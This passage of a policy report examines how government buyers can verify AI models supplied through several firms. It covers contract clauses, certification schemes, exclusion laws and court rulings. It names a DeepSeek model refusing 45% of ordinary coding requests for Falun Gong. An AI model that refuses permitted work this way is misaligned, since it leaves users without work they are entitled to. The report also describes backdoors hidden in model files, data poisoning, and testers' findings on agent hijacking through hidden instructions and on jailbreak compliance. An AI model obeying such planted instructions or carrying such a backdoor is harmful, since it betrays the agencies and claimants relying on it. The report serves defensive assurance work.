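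Both claims could be true, since assessors could have had free time in June 2026 and still have been far too few for the full programme. At 279 certificates a month, certifying the rest of the 78,085 suppliers would take nearly 23 years, and a certificate lasts only three. Even if assessors had issued all 2,900 certificates in the eight months since Phase 1 began, the rest would take more than 17 years at that pace. The number of assessors could have grown with demand, but the suspension gives firms less reason to train more.

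Other supporters of outside checks want to repair the programme. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard now. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), Davies reported that more than half of over 1,100 responses favoured the pause. Davies also wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. This criticism would apply even more strongly to an AI system whose model or instructions change every few weeks.

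By late October, a task force had outlined several options: clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information, credit for work under other security schemes, and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had not approved any of them. CMMC's difficulties show that the government announced more checking than suppliers and assessors could deliver, but they do not show that outside checks are less accurate than self-assessments. The number of certificates also can't show whether certified companies have fewer break-ins.

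### Penalties for untrue claims

When nobody checks a declaration in advance, the threat of a penalty afterwards may keep suppliers honest. The US False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

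MORSECORP, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle one such case. It had reported a score of 104 against the NIST standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 over similar allegations, and a research affiliate of Georgia Tech paid $875,000 in 2025.

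Whistleblowers brought all three cases, so the law can deter a supplier whose own staff know that a declaration is false, though the correction may come years late. It is much less useful against an honest mistake. If A had planted a backdoor in D's assistant, and D declared in good faith that there was none, D would probably not have broken this law. A declaration about something D can check, such as whether it recorded the hash of C's file, would be easier to enforce.

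### CSET's lessons for buying AI

Schoemaker draws five lessons from the cybersecurity rules. Governments should sort AI systems into risk categories, reserve compliance audits for the riskier ones, train procurement staff before the rules take effect, use outside auditors but make the final decision themselves, and require suppliers to report incidents. The first lesson is a response to 2024 OMB rules, under which an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line falls into the same category as an AI system that guides a missile.

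The record supports training most clearly, because inspectors found untrained staff and missing oversight in the same programme. It also supports limiting audits to riskier systems, but CMMC suggests this may not be enough. The Pentagon cut the number of suppliers needing outside checks by about 65%, and assessors still had far more work than they could do. A government that wants to audit AI suppliers should therefore count the available auditors before it decides how many systems to classify as high-risk.

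Schoemaker prefers to model outside audits on FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use. An outside assessor examines and reports on one cloud service, and the government decides whether to approve it. CMMC assessors examine a company's practices much more broadly, and critics objected that they were taking over a decision that belonged to the government. Schoemaker expects AI audits to be manageable because suppliers will usually sell AI as a single product. The benefits assistant would be harder to audit because, although D sells one product, an auditor who examined only D would miss what B did to the model and what E runs.

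The case for incident reporting is harder to judge. Schoemaker writes that contract rules have increased reporting, but gives no figures.

### Customer demand and supplier capacity

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make a related argument about AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) in *Driving AI Transparency*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman previously led US government efforts to promote software bills of materials (SBOMs). They argue that if experts only develop a common format, few companies may use it, and that if governments demand AIBOMs before anyone agrees on the contents, suppliers will face conflicting requests and may oppose AIBOMs altogether.

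They do not think the G7's list solves this, because it is voluntary and some of its entries are too open-ended to fill in consistently. They propose that industry, government and independent experts agree on a shorter list. Meanwhile, buyers would require only that a supplier keep an inventory of its AI components and be able to tell customers whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Contracts would require a full AIBOM later.

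CMMC supports their warning about demand that exceeds capacity. The evidence from SBOMs is more mixed. More than 24 commercial and open-source tools signed up for a US government showcase in 2024, so suppliers had ways to produce the inventories. Yet US agencies still don't have to ask for them. The tools may have developed partly because of demand elsewhere, since Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker with 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations around the world.

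The model legislation's timetable looks optimistic. It gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 to change the contract rules, about two years in total. The much simpler attestation form took nearly three years from executive order to approval, and CMMC took almost six from the original statute to Phase 1.

The audits also suggest that requesting and receiving information from suppliers is not enough if buyers can't use it. Friedman and Leiserson partly address this by proposing a working group on how customers would use AIBOMs, but an agency would still need staff who can compare an inventory with a new warning and decide what to do.

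They acknowledge another weakness in the simpler first step. The supplier keeps the inventory to itself, so the customer has to rely on a declaration that it exists and is good enough. They suggest that contract law and the False Claims Act could help if the requirements are clear. But the defence standard had 110 written requirements and a numerical score, and MORSECORP's false score still stood for more than two years. A buyer could reduce this risk by asking to see the records for a few randomly chosen components.

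Friedman and Leiserson also want suppliers to record what they do not know. D would then have to state that it has no information about A's training data, and that statement would be more useful to the agency than a signed assurance that the data were safe.

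## What current laws and contracts require of AI suppliers

US agencies don't have to ask for AIBOMs, but since 19 October 2026 many have had standard contract terms for buying language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, issued the terms as clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation. If the benefits agency were American and bought its letter-drafting assistant through GSA, firm D would have to accept the clause and pass parts of it on to some of its suppliers. The clause is mainly meant to protect the data an agency puts into a model, so a supplier that never handles that data may not be bound by it.

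### From a ban on foreign parts to tests of ownership

GSA's March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, allowed contractors to use only AI systems developed and produced in the United States and prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Kramarczyk and Robbins, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, report that industry objected immediately, partly because the ban extended to open-source data and research. D could have chosen an American model from A and still broken the rule, since AI software commonly depends on thousands of packages with maintainers in many countries. GSA postponed the clause and gave the public until 3 April to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

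GSA published a second draft on 17 June in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the draft replaced the ban with a requirement that contractors "maximize use" of models that met tests of ownership and control. A US company subject to US law had to develop, manage and operate the model, and no foreign government could be able to compel disclosure of government data. Companies under the influence of listed adversary governments could not develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control.

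GSA added the final text in late September to RGO-2026-01, a memo that collects changes to its acquisition rules. The three versions differ in several ways that matter for supply-chain assurance:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems that a contractor provides or uses for the contract | Large language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
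| Foreign components | Prohibited | Allowed if incidental and safe | Origin and control terms remain, with exceptions for some open models and software when D passes duties on |
| Suppliers covered | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vetting of suppliers | Contractor answers for their compliance | Due diligence | Best efforts to carry out due diligence |
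| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Any known failure by a supplier to follow the clause | Material violations of the clause |
| Contractor's liability for removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause applies to chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools, but not to a language model that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems. It also excludes AI that isn't built on a language model. For example, the clause would not apply if the benefits agency bought a program that used columns of figures to score claims for fraud, even though such a program can also have a backdoor.

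The clause is a class deviation, meaning GSA changed its rules for a group of contracts without first completing a formal rulemaking. A July version of the memo *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows contracting officers to use the new terms before the effective date and requires them to do so in new solicitations after it. They may also add the terms to existing contracts if the contractor gets something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation.

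GSA planned to include the clause in a 6 November update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking was still to come when the technology blogger Zava (2026) reviewed the clause on 27 November in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

### Vetting suppliers and reporting problems

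Under the final clause, D must show that it complies by providing three kinds of evidence: contract terms passed to subcontractors, attestations from those subcontractors, and records of its own due diligence. The records could be valuable if D had, for instance, checked B's signature and kept the result. But D could probably satisfy much of the requirement by collecting signed declarations, and this kind of evidence was often wrong when defence contractors assessed themselves.

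D must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. This could help if E admitted that its staff had copied claimants' letters, but not if C had compressed the wrong model without anyone noticing. It also isn't clear that such a mistake would violate the clause.

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or reduces the model's truthfulness or performance. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and any harm the supplier found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning.

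OpenAI reversed its faulty GPT-4o update within four days, so a supplier with a similar problem could meet the seven-day deadline after the episode was over. For the Claude bugs of 2025, the seven days would not have started until somebody found the bugs, weeks later. D also doesn't have to send this notice if it believes a change is harmless. An agency that practises continuous verification needs to know about every new file, because it can't rely on the supplier to recognise which changes are dangerous.

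The June draft came closer to meeting that need. Letson and colleagues report that it required 30 days' notice before a contractor added, replaced or materially changed a language model or a company in the supply chain. The agency could write a similar requirement into its order with D, and ask for the new file's hash with the notice.

### The right to test the assistant

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as the supplier has configured it for government users. It can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. The agency could therefore test the assistant with D's real system prompt. The March and June drafts let the government keep its test questions secret, so suppliers would find it harder to prepare for them.

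This right could also help the agency check whether E is running C's file, but its staff would need a trusted copy to compare it with. The June draft excused contractors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also gave the government ownership of custom developments, which the March draft had defined to include changes made by fine-tuning. B's model might count as a custom development because B trained it on the agency's letters. The agency should settle that question in the contract before B starts work, and ask for both the file and ownership of it.

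When a supplier plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. If a third party retires the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November, 61 days after telling developers. An integrator that depended on the model couldn't have promised its customers access after that date. The agency would have more control over an open-weight model, since it could keep the old file and have another company run it.

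The final clause also requires the contractor to summarize what a system did between receiving a request and answering it, if the system records this. The summary must cover the system's intermediate actions, the documents it retrieved, and its routing decisions (which model handled each request). The routing records could reveal that E had sent some requests to a cheaper model, unless E falsified them. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so agency staff should not treat it as evidence about a backdoor.

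At the end of the contract, D and its subcontractors must delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and search indexes, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The March draft required them to certify the deletion, while the final clause requires written documentation. Koses's memo may explain the change, because it limits GSA's ability to demand certifications. Deletion protects claimants' privacy but can destroy evidence. If a researcher found a backdoor in A's model a year later, investigators would want the exact files the agency used. The agency could direct D in writing to give it a copy of those files before deletion, and should at least record their hashes.

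### Open models and the exception that most of them don't get

The final clause distinguishes three kinds of open artefact:

| Term | What is public | Must D pass on the terms about origin and foreign control? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | The architecture, weights, code and datasets | No |
| Open-weight model | The weights, but not the training code or data | No exception |
| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute | No |

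The distinction has some logic, because an outsider can check a fully open model's training data for poisoned examples and read its training code, wherever its developer is based. The buyer of an open-weight model like A's knows much less about how the developer made it, so the developer's identity matters more.

An open model can still be unsafe. An outsider can't confirm that the published data produced the published weights, and could easily miss poisoned documents that look like ordinary text. The exception removes a contractual duty, but the agency should still test the model and record its hash.

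Companies objected strongly to the June draft's treatment of open models. NVIDIA argued that a publisher of open weights might never receive government data and could not fulfil the duties that contractors were supposed to pass on, which would exclude such models from government contracts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). NVIDIA had also signed a letter with more than 230 companies in support of open-weight models. The signatories warned that closed models were not inherently safe, because intruders could breach them and they could fail in ways that outsiders couldn't detect.

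GSA accepted NVIDIA's main point, that duties should follow the data, but this makes origin checks harder. If A only posts its weights online, it never handles the agency's data, so it probably isn't a subcontractor under the final definition and D has no duties to pass to it. The clause still sets requirements on origin and foreign control, with no exception for open-weight models. D would presumably have to investigate A's ownership itself. It could look up where A is incorporated, but not who had access to A's training cluster.

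### What the objectors won and lost

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Some came from contractors, including PSC, an association of government contractors. PSC (2026) welcomed the switch from a ban on foreign parts to a risk-based review. Other comments came from civil-society groups, which were more concerned about political control of models' answers.

The June draft had required models to follow "unbiased AI principles" because an executive order directs agencies to buy only models that do. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the final version, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) compares that version's wording with the June draft's.

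| Who objected | Objection | Result in the final clause |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Publishers of open weights would receive duties although they never see government data | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle the data, but open-weight models get no exception on foreign control |
| Palantir, a data-analysis company | A platform provider can't answer for models it doesn't control, and GSA should withdraw the rule | GSA went ahead; the main contractor stays responsible but owes only best efforts in vetting |
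| Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' association | Contractors can't guarantee neutrality or force another company to disclose a model's intermediate steps | Reasonable efforts at accuracy replace most of the neutrality terms; summaries cover steps that the system records |
| PSC | Suppliers need a phased timetable | The clause became mandatory for new contracts three weeks after GSA issued it |
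| Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar | The rules should define which records reveal how the government uses AI | GSA adopted a definition close to Tillipman's proposal |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups | The "unbiased AI principles" were a key concern | GSA removed the list, but can still ask for related documents and test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

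Tillipman's proposal was one of several made at GSA's July listening session. Alston & Bird reports that speakers also asked GSA to exclude logs and other system-generated data from the government's property. GSA partly agreed, excluding technical system information from its definition of a model's outputs. The June draft had already made other concessions. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that draft dropped the government's licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before termination for cause.

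Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that tests for bias were reasonable but that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. This ambiguity also affects assurance. The right to suspend a model under the clause no longer depends on performance problems, so an agency could suspend one because tests revealed a possible backdoor or because an official disliked its answers. Publishing the reason for a suspension, where security allowed, would help outsiders tell which had happened.

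Most of the public objections were about cost, responsibility and political neutrality. Contractors had little reason to ask for stricter technical evidence, and the civil-society groups had more urgent complaints.

### The final clause and the five firms

| Firm | Position under the final clause | Evidence the agency would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A, which trained and published the base model | Probably not a subcontractor, because it never handles agency data | A signed hash and a training record |
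| B, which fine-tuned it on old letters | Probably a subcontractor, because the letters are government data | A signed statement that connects its model to A's and to the letters |
| C, which compressed it | Probably not a subcontractor if it received only the weights | A statement of what it compressed, with what program and settings |
| D, the integrator | The main contractor, responsible for the whole clause | A signature covering the model, system prompt, templates and settings |
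| E, which runs the assistant | A subcontractor, because it processes every case | Hardware attestation that it is running C's file |

B's rights and duties depend on how the agency writes the contract. Both drafts prohibited fine-tuning a model on government data unless the contract required it. The contract should therefore state that B may train the assistant on the letters but may not use them for anyone else. B would then have a clear duty to protect and delete the letters, but no duty to prove that it trained the assistant only on them.

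C is the biggest gap. It changes every weight in the model and could replace the whole file, but it may never see a claimant's name. B's weights are arguably government data, because B derived them from the letters and a model can memorise parts of its training text. If so, C handles government data and D must pass the clause on to it. The agency shouldn't leave this open to argument, and could settle it by naming C in the contract.

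E has the most duties of the four suppliers. The final clause lets hosting and maintenance companies access government data only as far as the contract requires, which would limit what a foreign support team could read. D would also have to vet E with the same best efforts as any other subcontractor. But the agency would learn what E's machines were running only from E's records or by testing its answers.

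The March draft did not require hashes, signatures, provenance statements, inventories or repeatable compression. None of these appears among the final duties that *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Will and Zava describe. D might comply fully even if it gave the agency an unsigned model of unknown origin, provided it kept the data secure and sent its notices on time. The agency can still ask for stronger evidence in its own order, and D would have reason to agree if the contract depended on it.

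### The Pentagon's planned security framework

Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to write a policy for securing its AI systems throughout their lives. The policy must address malicious code in model files (including malicious pickle files), tampering with models, data leaks, hostile instructions in prompts, theft of a model through its answers, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and supply-chain attacks.

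Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework covers source code, weights, training data and methods as well as the finished system, so, unlike GSA's clause, it could apply to B's training script and C's compressed file. It must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insider threats, with stricter protection for the systems that attackers would most want.

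The act requires the department to build on existing standards, including NIST's publications and CMMC. Suppliers therefore avoid learning an entirely new scheme, but CMMC tests how a company protects information on its networks, so a supplier could meet all 110 of the underlying requirements and still fine-tune a model that arrived with a backdoor. If the department attaches the AI framework to CMMC while wider outside assessment remains suspended, suppliers themselves could provide most of the evidence.

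The department was due to give Congress an update on the framework in June 2026 and a report on its wider review of AI security in August. The act doesn't require the department to publish either document, so suppliers can't count on them for guidance. Neither section binds companies directly. The framework would bind them through contract terms once the department writes it into its purchasing rules.

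The act for fiscal year 2027 could change these plans. It was still before Congress on 3 December 2026, when The Washington Sun reported that members were considering adding new chip export controls to the bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). Export controls would affect who could buy chips but would not give the Pentagon evidence about a model's origin.

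### European duties that follow the product

The EU regulates suppliers through general laws as well as contracts. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and the AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose models. India, Australia and Britain rely more on guidance for buyers.

| Instrument | Does it bind, and whom? | Evidence it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
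| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, manufacturers of software and connected products, with lighter duties for importers and distributors | A risk assessment, technical documents and an SBOM |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, the models' developers | Technical documents and a public summary of training content, with exceptions for some open models |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, mainly the company that sells the system under its name, with most duties postponed | Technical documents, logs and a conformity assessment |
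| India's CERT-In guidelines | Not by themselves; a contract can make them binding | An AIBOM alongside other inventories |
| Australia's model clauses | Only if a buyer puts them in a contract | Disclosure and records of AI use |
| Britain's procurement note PPN 017 | Guidance for central government buyers, with optional questions for bidders | Bidders' answers about their use of AI |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the third-party components they use and keep an SBOM that covers at least the software's direct dependencies. Regulators can demand the SBOM, but customers have no general right to see it, so the benefits agency would still need a contract term giving it access. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

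It is unclear how much of the letter-drafting assistant the law covers. The law defines software as computer code, so a file that contains only weights may not count. A service that the agency uses entirely through a website may also fall outside the law. If D instead sells a program for caseworkers' computers, the law would cover the program and the remote processing it needs. Even then, D's SBOM could list every code library but omit the firm that compressed the model.

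The AI Act regulates models directly. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is excused from the first two duties, even if it doesn't publish its training data, unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. GSA, by contrast, gives no exception to a model whose developer publishes only the weights. If A qualified for the European exception, B might receive less information from A than from the developer of a closed model. The training summary would help somewhat, but it describes the data in general terms and doesn't list files and hashes.

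Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for benefits. An assistant that only puts a caseworker's decision into words would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would become so if D added a feature that assessed whether a claimant was entitled to payments.

D would then have to protect the system against data poisoning and model tampering, where appropriate. It would also need a written agreement with its component suppliers, setting out the information and technical access D needs to comply. This duty could apply to C, because C supplies a component even if it never sees government data. D could use the agreement to demand C's settings and a hash of the model that C received. Suppliers that publish components under free and open-source licences are exempt, except for general-purpose models. For most systems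 of this kind, D would assess its own compliance, so the agency might still have to rely on D's account of what C had sent.

The agency can't rely on these duties yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products covered by separate safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. An agency that signs a five-year contract now should therefore write the later duties into it, or D may not be obliged to keep the necessary records while it builds the system.

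### Guidance in India, Australia and Britain

In July 2025, ten months before the G7 published its minimum elements, India's cyber agency, CERT-In, issued guidelines on AIBOMs and on inventories of software, hardware and cryptography. The guidelines are for government bodies, essential services and the software industry, and set out what an AIBOM should record about a model, its data and its software dependencies. An Indian benefits agency could attach the guidelines to D's contract and reject a delivery without an AIBOM. It would still need to verify the entries, since D could copy them from a public model card that was incomplete or wrong.

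Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers model clauses that agencies can adapt when they buy AI or hire suppliers that use it. Their main advantage for assurance is that they require a supplier to disclose AI the buyer might not otherwise know about. The clauses bind a supplier only if an agency includes them in the contract, and a small agency may not have anyone who can judge the supplier's disclosures.

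Britain's procurement note PPN 017 gives central government departments optional questions to ask bidders about their use of AI in preparing the bid and delivering the service. Britain's voluntary code of practice on AI security has become the basis of a European technical standard. A department could ask D at the bidding stage which companies had changed the model and whether each would provide a signed statement. D might not know about C until it tried to answer, but it would have time to get C's statement or choose another model before the department signed a contract.

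## Excluding suppliers by nationality or by official designation

A government that can't get good evidence about a model can instead refuse to buy from certain suppliers. GSA's clause does some of this through its terms on foreign control, and other laws go further. A ban requires no testing and covers threats that tests would miss. But the buyer still has to work out who supplied each part, and must decide whom to ban without any evidence from the part itself.

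### US powers to exclude a supplier

Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), a council of officials from several agencies can recommend that the government exclude a supplier. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence then issues an exclusion order for the agencies in their area, and contractors must check a public database for such orders. The first published order, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from certain intelligence contracts.

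An agency head can also act without the council. Section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the same act, allows an agency head to exclude a supplier from that agency's own sensitive technology purchases, even as a subcontractor. The supplier then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

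The Pentagon has an older power to exclude suppliers under section 3252 of title 10, which Congress passed in 2010. It covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* sets out the procedure. The department's under secretary for intelligence assesses the risk, two other senior officials recommend action, and the secretary states in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The Pentagon can then reject a bidder or tell a main contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. If it limits disclosure of its reasons on security grounds, the supplier can't challenge the exclusion in a bid protest.

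Congress sometimes names companies itself. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models across the Pentagon, as well as those from companies linked to High-Flyer, the investment firm that funds DeepSeek. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, adds that a separate section effectively bans DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

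Lawyers disagree about how much further the Pentagon ban goes. Kraus reads the act as requiring the secretary only to consider guidance on other AI from adversary nations, companies under their influence, and companies on certain US government lists. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, treats AI from all these sources as "covered AI" that contractors may not use. A defence contractor could therefore still use Alibaba's Qwen models under Kraus's reading, unless the secretary or another rule prohibited them, but not under Freshfields'.

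None of these powers automatically stops a civilian benefits agency from using a Chinese model, though a FASCSA order could.

### The European proposal

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries as a cybersecurity concern and list suppliers under their control as high-risk. The EU could then prohibit those suppliers' components in important systems across 18 critical sectors, including public administration. Mobile network operators would have 36 months to remove listed suppliers' equipment from the key parts of their networks.

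The proposal mainly addresses what the Commission calls non-technical risk, such as a foreign government's power to give a supplier secret orders. A company could therefore pass every technical test and still be put on the list. Parliament and the member states would have to approve the rules before they took effect. It is also less clear how the rules would apply to a file of model weights than to a radio mast.

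### Whether origin predicts risk

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The government could order a Chinese developer to alter a model, and the developer might be unable to refuse or to warn its customers. This risk exists even if nothing is wrong with the developer's current models. Two studies from 2025 offer evidence about the models themselves.

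The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests measured agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the leading US models to follow the malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the US models with 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did.

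These are good reasons not to let R1-0528 run an agent that handles case records. They are not evidence of tampering, because a developer that spent less effort on safety training would probably get similar results. CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to choose American models, but outsiders can repeat many of the tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A study of one Chinese company can't show what Chinese companies have in common. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English.

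The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 for something closer to a backdoor. Its researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the background details and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 requests. Without politically sensitive details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. That rose to 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

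Each variation produced about 250 programs, so the Tibet result means roughly 68 flawed programs, compared with 48 at the normal rate. A gap that large would be unusual if the researchers had tried only one phrase, but they tried many, so the most striking results are partly luck. They also used a language model to judge the code. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's political line had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work.

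The difference between this and a planted backdoor might not matter to a user in Tibet. But neither study shows deliberate tampering, and neither can establish that nationality predicts risk. Testing that would require comparing several developers from each country and allowing for differences in safety training.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also ban suppliers on grounds other than nationality. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That month, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that no domestic company had received the label before.

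The same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its models.

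In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible in surveillance. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

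On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

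The Pentagon followed with formal designations under both section 3252 and section 4713. Anthropic challenged them in different courts, and the two laws define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
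| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### The two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond. Lin also held that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not one of them.

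The Pentagon had broken its own procedure as well. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The record also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's written view that the company was an unacceptable threat. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

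The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a conflict.

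Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's final opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" to conclude that continuing to use Claude was a risk under the act. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

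The different definitions explain part of the disagreement. The government argued that a loss in California would not decide the other case because the designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). But the definitions can't explain why one court saw retaliation for speech and the other saw a dispute over contract terms.

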